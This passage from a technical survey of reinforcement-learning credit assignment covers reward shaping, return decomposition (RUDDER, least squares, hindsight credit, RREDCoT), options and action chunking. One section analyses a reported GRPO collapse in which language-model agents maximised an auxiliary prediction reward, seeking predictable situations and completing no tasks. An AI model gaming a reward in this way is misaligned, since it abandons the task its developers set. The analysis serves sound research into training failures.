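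Cheng and colleagues split the policy's shortfall against the optimum into two terms. One, which they call regret, is how far the policy falls short in the modified task. With a shorter horizon, the agent can reduce this term with less data. The other is the bias from solving the modified task instead of the original. It is zero for every $\lambda$ if $h = V^*$. If $h$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ everywhere, after adding a constant if necessary, the bias is at most

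$$\left(\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^2 \varepsilon$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.95 shortens this to 17 steps, with a bias bound of $35\varepsilon$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 shortens it to one step but raises the bound to $10{,}000\varepsilon$.

Adding a constant to $h$ makes no difference, so the heuristic's usefulness depends on how it ranks states relative to each other. Cheng and colleagues show this in a chain of ten cells where the best policy is to go right, but a short-sighted agent goes left. They tried two heuristics, the value function of the short-sighted policy and that of a random policy. The random policy earns even less from the starting cell, but its values follow the same trend as the optimal ones. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent found the best policy with the random policy's values but not with the short-sighted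 policy's.

Overestimates can also do harm, because they attract the agent to states that are worse than they look. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if looking one step ahead never gives a lower number than the heuristic itself:

$$\max_a\big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]\big) \ge h(s)$$

The value function of any policy meets this condition, as do value estimates from old data that use worst-case values where data are lacking. For improvable heuristics, the bias depends only on how much they underestimate the values of states along the optimal policy's path.

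During training, $\lambda$ rises from an initial value toward 1, so the agent relies on the heuristic first and gradually shifts to the original task. Kearns and Singh's schedule goes in the opposite direction, from long returns to short ones, because their learner's estimates improve over time. Here the heuristic does not improve, while the agent keeps gathering data of its own.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with 30 random seeds per condition. For four tasks, they trained a network on trajectories from earlier policies to predict returns, and used it as the heuristic. The agent learned faster on all four, though the gain was minor on one, and on another it may have settled on a worse solution. The same schedule with a heuristic of zero brought no improvement. Plain potential-based shaping with the learned heuristic did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues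 attribute this to shaping not shortening the horizon and to it changing the scale of rewards and values, to which the learning algorithm is very sensitive.

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule kept $\lambda$ almost constant at 0.95, so the result provides little evidence for raising $\lambda$ during training. When Cheng and colleagues tried other constant values, performance dropped above 0.98. A higher $\lambda$ means less bias, so they conclude that the speedup came from the shorter horizon.

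### What a rough guess can rule out

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) studies how much data a heuristic estimate $\tilde V$ of the optimal value $V^*$ can save. It assumes the estimate is accurate up to a factor $\beta$, so that $V^*(s) \le \beta\tilde V(s)$ in every state. The paper modifies UCBVI, an algorithm that overestimates the value of rarely tried actions by giving them a bonus, which shrinks as they are tried more. The modified version makes the bonus proportional to $\tilde V$ instead of the horizon $H$, and caps the value estimate for each state at $\beta\tilde V(s)$.

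The cap can eliminate whole regions. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal on the left, and its starting position is worth 10. The estimate for the first cell on the right is 4, so with $\beta = 1.5$ that cell's value is capped at $1.5 \times 4 = 6$. With high probability, the algorithm's estimate for going left never falls below 10, so once it has learned where a step right leads, it stops going right and never explores the cells beyond. With $\beta = 3$, the cap is 12, and the estimate doesn't rule out any cells.

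Over $K$ episodes, the leading term of the regret bound is of order

$$H\beta\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{S_{\mathrm{rem}}\,A\,K}$$

up to logarithms, where $\tilde V_{\max}$ is the largest estimate and $S_{\mathrm{rem}}$ the number of states that remain. Eliminating half of the states lowers this term by only 29%, so the savings are large when the estimate rules out nearly everything. The factor $\beta\tilde V_{\max}$ replaces a second factor of $H$, which helps if achievable returns are well below the maximum.

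In simulated mazes, the algorithm with both changes had the lowest regret, and the cap usually contributed more than the smaller bonus. The advantage was much greater in a corridor with a wrong side than in one that led only to the goal, where there was nothing to rule out. Gupta and colleagues made their estimates by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, so the simulations don't show how easily a designer could produce such an estimate. The guarantee also applies to an algorithm that doesn't add $\tilde V$ to the rewards. An ordinary learner that receives the information in $\tilde V$ as shaping rewards may use it less well.

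### When agents earn rewards for being right about the future

Potential-based shaping should have no effect under GRPO. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so shaping changes their returns by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group average removes it. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how a reward that looks much like potential-based shaping can still destroy a policy.

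Wang trained language model agents on ALFWorld, the household simulation, where success earns 10 points and failure none. At each step, the agent also predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location. A program scored the prediction between 0 and 1, and the agent received

$$r_{\mathrm{pred}}(t) = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the score and $c = 0.1$. These rewards telescope as well, so they can change an attempt's total by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

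Eleven runs with this reward and GRPO's usual normalization collapsed, across models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, although the two larger models improved at first. By the end, the ALFWorld agents predicted their observations perfectly but used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. The name "dark room" comes from a puzzle in theories of the brain about why an agent that wants to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

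Wang identifies GRPO's division by the standard deviation as the cause. When every attempt in a group fails, the prediction rewards account for most of the remaining differences in return. If $s_i$ is the total change in score during attempt $i$, with mean $\bar s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the advantage is approximately

$$\frac{c\,(s_i - \bar s)}{c\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

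Making the reward smaller doesn't help, because the coefficient cancels. If four failed attempts get prediction rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, the best of them gets an advantage of 1.34. If one attempt in four had solved the task, it would have got 1.73. A difference of a few hundredths of a point therefore has nearly as much influence as a success, in a group that would have left the policy unchanged without the prediction rewards.

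The effect was even stronger in Wang's implementation, because it pooled the steps of all attempts in a group, up to 200 steps, and normalized each step's reward. Telescoping limits the sum of the rewards over an attempt but not the spread of the rewards for single steps. The advantages in failed groups reached 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division. They were about as large with $c = 0.01$ as with $c = 0.1$, and both runs collapsed. The process then reinforces itself, because the policy moves toward predictable situations, succeeds less often and produces more groups in which every attempt fails.

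The theorem by Ng and colleagues doesn't cover this case anyway. Its potential has to be a fixed function of the state, whereas $\Phi_t$ scores the agent's own prediction and changes as the agent learns. But Wang's experiments point to the normalization as the decisive factor. The table gives success rates for the model with 4 billion parameters in 140 test games:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
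| Ordinary GRPO | 42.9% |
| With prediction rewards | 0.7% |
| With prediction rewards, leaving out groups in which every attempt failed | 40.7% |
| With prediction rewards, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No prediction rewards, without dividing by the standard deviation | 57.9% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction rewards still brought no measurable benefit. When Wang removed the division from a run that had already collapsed, the policy didn't recover.

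Amplified noise alone didn't cause a collapse. When Wang replaced the prediction rewards with random ones of the same variance, success in tests during training fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO, but didn't reach zero. The agent can increase its prediction rewards by making its surroundings more predictable, but it can't learn to control random rewards. Most of these comparisons used a single run per condition, and all used models from one family. The prediction reward also ruined training on WebShop, a simulated online store, and removing the division again prevented this. On ALFWorld, the same prediction rewards didn't cause a collapse with PPO or with a method that normalizes over the entire batch instead of within each group.

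## Return decomposition: dividing a final reward among earlier steps

Potential-based shaping needs a guess about which states are promising, and somebody has to supply it. Return decomposition instead learns step rewards from the agent's own attempts and their final results. It replaces a final reward $R$ with rewards $\hat r_0, \dots, \hat r_T$ for single steps, such that

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \hat r_t = R$$

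Many divisions satisfy this condition, including one that leaves the whole reward at the last step, and the methods choose different ones. They also differ in whether a learner can use the resulting numbers directly as credit or has to treat them as rewards and still account for those that come later.

### Rewarding changes in a prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that reads an attempt step by step and keeps a memory of what it has read. After each step $t$, the network predicts the final return from everything so far. With $g_t$ for this prediction, the new rewards are

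$$\hat r_0 = g_0, \qquad \hat r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

The rewards assigned to the steps add up to the last prediction, $g_T$. An extra reward of $R - g_T$ at the end corrects any prediction error, so the total is exactly $R$.

ml-jku's *Blog post to RUDDER* illustrates the method with an agent that needs a key to open the door to a treasure. Suppose the treasure is worth 1, the agent finds the key in 40% of its attempts, and half of those attempts reach the treasure. An accurate network then makes these predictions in a successful attempt:

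| Event | Prediction afterward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Wandering around | 0.2 | 0 |
| Picking up the key | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Walking to the door | 0.5 | 0 |
| Opening the door | 1 | +0.5 |
| Taking the treasure | 1 | 0 |

If the agent picks up the key but runs out of time, the prediction drops from 0.5 to 0 at the end. The last step gets −0.5, and the total is zero, which matches the final reward.

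After the agent picks up the key, rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 are equally likely, so the expected future reward is zero. This holds at every step if the predictions are exact. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an action's average immediate reward then equals its expected return, apart from an offset that is the same for all actions in that state. The learner can compare actions without looking ahead at all. (Apart from the first step, shaping with the policy's value as the potential would give the same rewards here.)

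An ordinary critic that receives only the current state has to infer at every step that the agent is holding the key, and each small error creates a spurious reward. The LSTM, a recurrent network, can store this fact in memory once and leave its prediction unchanged until something else happens. Errors in successive predictions also tend to be similar, so much of the error cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

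But the network can also learn to ignore the key. An open door is enough to predict the treasure, so a network that receives complete states can do well without remembering what happened earlier. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away. To avoid it, they give the network the changes between successive states, so it has to remember earlier events to predict the return.

They tested RUDDER on a small task in which only the first of two possible actions brings a bonus. After that choice, the agent moves at random between "charged" and "neutral" states, whatever it does. Visits to charged states change the final reward, but their effect averages zero. The table gives the average number of episodes before the agent reliably chose the better action, over 100 trials:

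| Steps before the reward | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

The Monte Carlo learner averages complete returns, so it has to average out the noise from all the random visits. Q-learning has to pass information back from the final reward to the first choice. RUDDER's network learns what each visit contributes and so assigns the bonus to the first step. Its learning time therefore hardly depends on the delay. However, the task has only six states and one decision to learn. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe the speedup as exponential in the delay, but these figures grow more slowly than that. Q-learning's episode count rises by a factor of about 2.6 when the delay doubles from 10 to 20, and by 2.7 when it doubles again.

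On 52 Atari games, the gain was much smaller. Adding RUDDER to PPO raised final scores in 29 games and lowered them in 23. It helped most in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where the network moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards aren't delayed, and that it has problems with very long sequences. It also needs many attempts to train the network. *Align-RUDDER* replaces the LSTM with a method from bioinformatics that aligns successful sequences to find the steps they share. It can work with as few as two demonstrations, and it mined a diamond in Minecraft, though not often.

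### What a wrong prediction does

If a redistribution keeps each attempt's total reward the same, the best policy also stays the same, even if the network's predictions are poor. This guarantee applies to a learner that maximizes the sum of the new rewards, but RUDDER learns quickly in the small task because it uses only the immediate ones.

If the network's prediction doesn't change at the key and first rises at the door, the door gets +0.8 and the key gets nothing, though the total is still 1. A learner that uses only immediate rewards then gets no reward for picking up the key. A learner that adds up all rewards from the key onward gets 0.8 in half of the attempts with the key and −0.2 in the other half. The average is the correct +0.3, but the standard deviation is 0.5. With an accurate network, the immediate reward for the key would be +0.3 every time. Choosing between immediate and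 summed rewards is the same as choosing between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ in PPO.

*TRACER* (2026) combines coarse credit with a learned predictor in an agent that decides how much of each tool's output to keep in its context. The method spreads a penalty evenly over the active tools, then adds credit from a model that estimates how much the later cost would have changed if the agent had kept a given tool's output in full. If that model is wrong, the even share still gives the policy some training signal.

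### Fitting rewards that add up

The least-squares method that Efroni and colleagues analyzed directly fits step rewards whose sums match the totals, without making predictions for each prefix. For large tasks, *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which a neural network, $\hat r_\theta(s,a)$, outputs the step rewards.

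In the key-and-door task, least squares assigns a reward of 1 to the door and 0 to the key, because attempts that include the key but not the door earn nothing. Since these rewards are immediate, the learner no longer has to look ahead from the door to the treasure, but it still has to look ahead from the key to the door.

Uniform redistribution is simpler. Every step of an attempt gets an equal share, and each state-action pair gets the average of its shares over all attempts. Take the warehouse robot from earlier, for which shelf A is worth 2 points and shelf B 1 point. It makes three trips of two visits each:

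| Trip | Total | Equal share per visit |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 4 | 2 |
| A, B | 3 | 1.5 |
| B, B | 2 | 1 |

Shelf A's average share is 1.83 and shelf B's is 1.17. The order is right, but the difference is 0.67 instead of 1 because each shelf gets part of the other's reward in the mixed trip. Least squares recovers the true values, 2 and 1, exactly.

The drawback of least squares is its cost. For an attempt of 1,000 steps, the network has to evaluate all 1,000 to learn from one total. Ren and colleagues reduce this by sampling $K$ of the $T$ steps at random, as a set $I$, and scaling up their sum:

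$$\hat R_I = \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in I}\hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)$$

On average, $\hat R_I$ equals the full sum. But the loss squares the error, and the expected square of a random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. If $v$ is the variance of the predicted step rewards within the attempt, the standard formula for sampling without replacement gives

$$\mathbb{E}_I\big[(R-\hat R_I)^2\big] = \Big(R-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2 + \frac{T^2 v}{K}\cdot\frac{T-K}{T-1}$$

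The first term is the least-squares loss. The second penalizes differences between the rewards assigned to the steps of an attempt, which pushes the division toward equal shares. With $K = T$ the penalty disappears, and the method is ordinary least squares. With $K = 1$ and attempts of equal length, the best fit is uniform redistribution, which gives 1.83 and 1.17 for the robot.

With 1,000 steps and $K = 64$, the network evaluates 6.4% of the steps, and the penalty's weight is 1.5% of its value at $K = 1$. If step rewards average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total is 1,000, and its estimate has a standard error of 500 at $K = 1$ and about 60 at $K = 64$.

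Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that received the sum of their usual rewards only at the end of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Over 30 runs per task, it generally learned faster and found better policies than RUDDER and uniform redistribution. Larger values of $K$ tended to do better, although the gain above 64 was marginal in most tasks. All conditions used batches of 256 steps, so a larger $K$ also meant fewer attempts per batch, with four at $K = 64$ and two at $K = 128$.

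Removing the penalty by subtracting an estimate of the variance lowered performance in most tasks. Slightly favoring equal shares therefore seems to help, even though making all shares equal loses information.

### When many divisions fit equally well

The penalty helps because totals often don't determine the step rewards. If the robot always visits A and then B, every trip earns 3 points. Values of 3 for A and 0 for B fit perfectly, as do 0 and 3, and more trips of the same kind won't distinguish between them. The penalty selects 1.5 for each, which is also wrong but limits the error for either shelf.

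All these answers predict the robot's total correctly as long as it keeps making the same trip. For a trip that visits A twice, they predict 6, 0 or 3 points instead of the true 4. The problem gets worse as attempts get longer. A hundred attempts of 1,000 steps each provide only 100 totals for as many as 100,000 different state-action pairs, so a flexible network can match all the totals with step rewards that are useless for training a policy.

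### Decomposing into sub-trajectories

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, use units between a single step and a complete attempt. They cut an attempt at a random step $c$ and train a recurrent network $\hat R_{\mathrm{sub}}$ to give the two parts rewards that add up to the total:

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{sub}}(\tau_{0:c}) + \hat R_{\mathrm{sub}}(\tau_{c:T}) \approx R$$

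where $\tau_{0:c}$ contains the first $c$ steps. The network only has to divide each total in two, and the many possible cuts turn one attempt into many training examples. A part's reward can depend on the order of events within it, and doesn't have to be a sum over its steps. RUDDER's network predicts how the whole attempt will end, whereas this one estimates how much the part has earned so far.

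The method's reward for step $t$ is the difference $\hat R_{\mathrm{sub}}(\tau_{0:t+1}) - \hat R_{\mathrm{sub}}(\tau_{0:t})$. This difference depends on the entire history, so a second network learns its average for each state and action. Lin and colleagues removed the second network in four tasks, and performance fell in all of them. They explain that history-dependent rewards make the learning problem unstable for a policy that sees only the current state.

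The number of cuts sets the size of the unit. With no cuts, the network learns to predict complete attempts and gets no training in dividing them. With a cut after every step, the method becomes step-by-step decomposition, and the network can no longer use the order of events. Lin and colleagues compared 0, 1, 5, 10, 100 and the maximum number of cuts on four simulated robots, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Both extremes did badly, and one or five cuts gave the best result in every task. So the best units for learning the decomposition were hundreds of steps long, although the policy still received a separate reward for each step.

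In the main comparison, on seven tasks with five runs each, the method beat RUDDER on every task. It learned faster than uniform redistribution and the method of Ren and colleagues on most of them, but did slightly worse than both on the one where a humanoid robot has to stand up. The rewards in these tasks are sums over steps, such as distance covered, which suits all methods of this kind.

### Asking which action led to the outcome

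Hindsight credit assignment starts from the outcome and looks back. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare the policy's probability of an action, $\pi(a \mid s)$, with $h(a \mid s, z)$, the probability that the agent took this action given that the return turned out to be $z$. If the outcome makes the action no more or less likely in hindsight, the action was irrelevant to it. The advantage is

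$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a \mid s,z)}\right) z \;\middle|\; s,a\right]$$

Suppose the agent in the key-and-door task has to turn left at the start to get the key, and does so 40% of the time. It turned left in every successful attempt, so $h = 1$ and the factor is $1 - 0.4/1 = 0.6$. Half of the attempts that turn left succeed, so the average credit for turning left is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, the same as RUDDER's reward for the key. Jumps that have no effect are as common in successful attempts as in general, so their factor is zero, even for a jump just before the treasure.

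The formula assumes that each action could have led to every return that occurs. Turning right never leads to the treasure, so the formula gives it a credit of zero instead of the correct −0.2. A second version avoids this problem by using the later states in which rewards arrive:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a\mid s,s_k)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,r_k\right]$$

Here $h_k$ is the probability of the action given the state $k$ steps later, and the average covers all attempts from $s$, whichever action they started with. Without discounting, turning left gets $1/0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.5$ and turning right gets 0, which are both correct. One success therefore also provides information about the action the agent didn't take.

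Both versions need $h$, which the agent can learn by training a classifier to predict which action it took from the state and the outcome. They don't need to divide the reward into shares that add up. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies learning these probabilities from limited data as an open practical question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) aims to make the estimates more stable. Small errors in the estimates can change the factor a lot. If an action has a probability of 0.1 under the policy and 0.05 in hindsight, the factor is −1. If the classifier estimates 0.01 instead of 0.05, the factor becomes −9.

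### Redistribution over a reasoning trace

A language model that reasons before it answers has the same problem as the agent with the key, because its reward comes only after thousands of tokens. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies RUDDER's idea to segments of the reasoning and uses the language model itself as the predictor. It splits the reasoning at markers such as line breaks, then merges neighboring segments in which the model had little uncertainty about the next token.

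The method requires a reference answer $y^*$ and a worked solution $u^*$. With $c_t$ for the question and the first $t$ segments, the unnormalized credit for segment $t$ is

$$\big[p(y^*\mid c_t) - p(y^*\mid c_{t-1})\big] + \big[p(u^*\mid c_t) - p(u^*\mid c_{t-1})\big]$$

The first bracket measures how much the segment would raise the probability of the correct answer if the model stopped reasoning there. The second uses the probability of the reference solution as a stand-in for what further reasoning could achieve. The model only has to score existing text, which takes much less compute than generating continuations. Scoring one trace for each of 500 mathematics problems took about 0.3 GPU-hours, while sampling 20 continuations at each boundary took about 80.

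The estimate is biased because it ignores every successful solution except the reference. If the reference solves a geometry problem with similar triangles and the model uses coordinates, a good step can lose credit because it makes the reference solution less likely. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could be nonsensical when a problem has several very different solutions, but they expect this to be rare in mathematics. In their tests, the credit correlated fairly well with values from sampled continuations, especially late in the trace.

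They trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 500 steps, with up to 25,000 tokens per response:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH-500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

RREDCoT did better on four of the five, but the margins are small. Each AIME contest has 30 questions, and the model tried each one eight times, so the lead in 2024 is 14 of 240 attempts. Ielanskyi and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. GRPO got its reward from an answer checker, while RREDCoT seems to have used the probability of the reference answer, so some of the gain may come from the reward and not from how RREDCoT divided it. RREDCoT also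 needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, and the comparison doesn't show what GRPO would have achieved with the same amount.

Ielanskyi and colleagues argue that their shares preserve the best policy because they add up to 1. But RUDDER's theorem is about maximizing the sum of the new rewards, while RREDCoT multiplies each token's gradient only by that token's own share, so it depends on accurate shares, as RUDDER does when it uses immediate rewards alone. In the main experiment, the normalization makes the shares' absolute values add up to 1, so the shares themselves add up to less than 1 whenever some are negative.

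For problems without a reference solution, they tried using the model's own answer instead. The shares then show which segments made that answer more likely, so in a failed attempt the segments that led to the wrong answer get most of the blame. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way on responses of at most 1,024 tokens scored higher than a published GRPO-trained model on three benchmarks and lower on two. With this variant, a model can improve only on problems it already solves some of the time.

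## Options and macro-actions: making each decision last longer

Return decomposition leaves the number of decisions unchanged. If a robot needs 100 steps to cross a building, it has 100 choices to learn about, no matter how the learner divides the final reward. If each choice commits the robot to ten steps toward some door, it has only ten choices to learn about.

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) calls such a course of action an option. An option has a start condition (the set of states in which the agent may choose it), an internal policy that picks the actions while it runs, and a stopping rule $\beta(s)$, the probability that it ends when the agent reaches state $s$. For example, a robot can choose the option of opening a door only if a door is in front of it. The internal policy then reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends once the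 door is open. A single action counts as an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose between single actions and longer options.

### Fewer decisions at the top

Suppose the agent chooses option $o$ in state $s$, and the option ends $k$ steps later in state $s'$. Q-learning then makes one update for the whole stretch:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\Big]$$

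Here $r$ is the discounted reward collected while the option runs, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The exponent $k$ makes discounting depend on the number of steps, not the number of choices. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward after 100 steps is worth 0.37 at the start, whether the agent earned it with 100 single actions or with ten options. Without the exponent, the agent would favor long options just because later rewards would be discounted less.

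Assume that the robot's only reward comes at the end, that its estimates start at zero, and that it has four choices at every decision:

| | Single actions | Options of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per episode | 100 | 10 |
| Episodes on the same route before the first decision's estimate changes | 100 | 10 |
| Possible sequences of decisions | About $10^{60}$ | About a million |

However, the best route may not be among the million. Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms connected by doorways, and gave the agent options for walking from anywhere in a room to either of its doorways. When the goal was a doorway, two rounds of planning with these options produced an optimal policy for every cell, while two rounds with single moves reached only the cells within two moves of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, no option led there. An agent with only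 the doorway options could still stumble on the goal because its moves sometimes went astray. At first it found the goal sooner than an agent with only single moves, but it did worse in the long run.

An agent can avoid some of this loss by checking at every step whether switching to another option would be worth more than continuing, and switching if so. Sutton and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as one that always finishes each option.

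### Credit inside an option

The agent has nothing to learn inside the doorway options if an engineer has programmed them, but if it has to learn them itself, it must again assign credit to all 100 actions. One approach gives each option a subgoal and rewards the agent for reaching it, but this reward ignores what happens after the option ends.

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, train the internal policies and the stopping rules on the task's own reward. Let $Q(s,o)$ be the value of being in state $s$ with option $o$ running, and $V(s)$ the value of choosing a new option there. The value of a single action $a$ inside option $o$ is then

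$$Q_U(s,o,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(1-\beta_o(s')\big)\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets applies when the option continues, and the second when it ends. Bacon and colleagues use this value as the multiplier in the policy gradient, with $Q(s,o)$ as a baseline. Credit inside an option is therefore as fine as in PPO, with one value per action, and depends just as much on an accurate critic.

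The stopping rule has a gradient of its own. If $\vartheta$ are its parameters, then

$$\nabla_\vartheta J \;\propto\; -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\vartheta\,\beta_o(s')\,\big(Q(s',o) - V(s')\big)\Big]$$

The difference $Q(s',o) - V(s')$ is the advantage of continuing over choosing again. If continuing is worth 0.7 and choosing again is worth 0.8, the difference is −0.1, so the update makes stopping more likely. The update is a gradual version of the interruption rule.

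On a four-room grid, the agent learned options that tended to end near the doorways, although nobody had programmed it to treat doorways as important. When Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, the agent recovered faster than two learners that used single actions.

### Why learned options shrink

The same gradient tends to eliminate long options. If the agent always picks the most valuable option when it chooses again, $V(s')$ is the largest of the option values, so $Q(s',o) - V(s')$ is never positive. The gradient therefore either makes stopping more likely or leaves its probability unchanged. Choosing again carries no penalty, and an agent that reconsiders at every step can do everything that a committed agent can.

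Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, observed this collapse in Atari games, where the probability of ending an option at each step soon rose to 100% and every option lasted one step. To prevent this, they add a deliberation cost $\eta$, a penalty the agent receives each time it switches options. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ after each step, the penalty per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\,\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $\eta$ for one-step options but only $0.11\,\eta$ for options with $\kappa = 0.9$.

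In the gradient, $\eta$ is added to the advantage of continuing, which becomes $Q(s',o) - V(s') + \eta$. With $\eta = 0.02$, the update makes continuing more likely unless another option is better by more than 0.02. If $\eta$ is larger than every such difference, the gradient makes stopping less likely everywhere, and options lengthen until they last the whole episode. The agent then chooses one option at the start, and that option's internal policy picks every action, much as in an agent without options.

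The table gives final scores for the version of the cost that counts only the next possible switch. A3C learns without options, and its scores are only roughly comparable because its games began from different positions.

| | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options, no cost | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| Options, $\eta = 0.01$ | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| Options, $\eta = 0.02$ | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
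| Options, $\eta = 0.03$ | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| A3C | 284 | 6,723 | 552 | 28,766 |

A moderate cost helped in all four games, but A3C still scored higher in three of them. The cost therefore recovered much of the performance lost when options collapsed, but these results don't show that options beat single actions. The right cost depends on the game, because its effect is relative to the size of the rewards. In Amidar, where the player must cover a grid of paths, the options trained with a cost ended mainly at intersections.

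*The Termination Critic* (2019) trains an option's stopping rule on an objective other than the return, such as ending in states that many routes pass through. It trains only the option's internal policy to maximize reward.

### How much of the benefit is better credit?

Agents with two levels of decisions have solved tasks on which ordinary agents made almost no progress. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) asked whether this is because longer decisions make learning easier or improve exploration. Longer decisions help exploration because random choices cancel less when each one lasts longer. After 100 random steps to the left or right, a walker is typically about 10 steps from the start. If it keeps each random direction for ten steps, the distance is about 32.

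Nachum and colleagues used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to get through a corridor or push blocks. In the best two-level agent, an upper policy set a new target position every ten steps, and a lower policy earned rewards for approaching it. The interval affected both the data the agent collected and the updates it made, so they varied it separately for each. For the updates, an interval longer than one step was crucial on two tasks, but lengthening it further brought no consistent gain. For exploration, longer intervals tended to help on three of the four tasks.

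In the next experiment, an ordinary one-level agent learned from a mixture of its own experience (70%) and the two-level agent's (30%). If long decisions made credit assignment much easier, this agent should have done worse than the two-level agent even with good data. With three-step returns, it matched the two-level agent on three tasks and was slightly worse on the fourth.

Finally, they gave one-level agents a similar way to explore. One method switched at random between an agent trained on the task and another trained to reach random positions, and kept each in control for several steps. The other switched among five agents trained on the task. Each method matched the two-level agent on three of the four tasks.

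Nachum and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to exploration, though they don't give a percentage. They attribute the rest mainly to multi-step returns, which an ordinary agent can also use. An ordinary agent that used multi-step returns but explored in the usual way still failed. The study covers one type of robot and decisions of fixed length, with five runs per condition, and it doesn't test whether options learned on one task help with another. Still, it weakens the case for longer decisions as a solution to credit assignment, because on these tasks a learner could get nearly all of the credit-related gain without them.

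### Committing to a chunk of actions

Multi-step returns cause a problem when the data come from an older policy, because they include rewards that depend on later actions the current policy might not take. Suppose a robot has to grasp a cup and then lift it. After the grasp, the cup is upright or tilted with equal probability, and each case needs a different kind of lift. The old policy always lifted straight up, so it succeeded half the time. The current policy looks at the cup first and always succeeds. Two-step returns from the old data average 0.5 for the grasp, although it is worth 1 under the current policy.

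Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, avoid this bias by making the second action part of what the critic evaluates. Their policy chooses a chunk of $h$ actions at once and executes them without looking at the state in between. The critic estimates the value of the complete chunk:

$$Q(s_t, a_t,\dots,a_{t+h-1}) \leftarrow \sum_{i=0}^{h-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^h\, Q(s_{t+h}, a_{t+h},\dots,a_{t+2h-1})$$

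In the example, the critic correctly assigns the 0.5 to "grasp, then lift straight up". Information about rewards travels back $h$ steps per update, as with an ordinary $h$-step return, but the rewards now come from exactly the actions being evaluated. The final term can still contain the critic's errors.

However, the robot can no longer look at the cup before lifting it, so no chunk succeeds more than half the time. Also, the update is proven unbiased only if whoever produced the data chose each chunk from its starting state alone. A human operator who watches the cup will lift straight up only when it is upright. In that operator's data, "grasp, then lift straight up" always works, so the critic learns a value of 1 for a chunk that is worth 0.5 when the robot executes it blindly. This error disappears if the outcome of each action is certain, but chunking doesn't remove it in general.

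Li and colleagues tested chunks of five actions on 25 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each agent trained for a million steps on recorded data and then for another million with practice of its own. The table shows average success rates for two algorithms that keep the policy close to the recorded behavior:

| Algorithm | Single actions | Single actions with multi-step returns | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
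| FQL | 58% | 57% | 86% |
| BFN | 63% | 50% | 86% |

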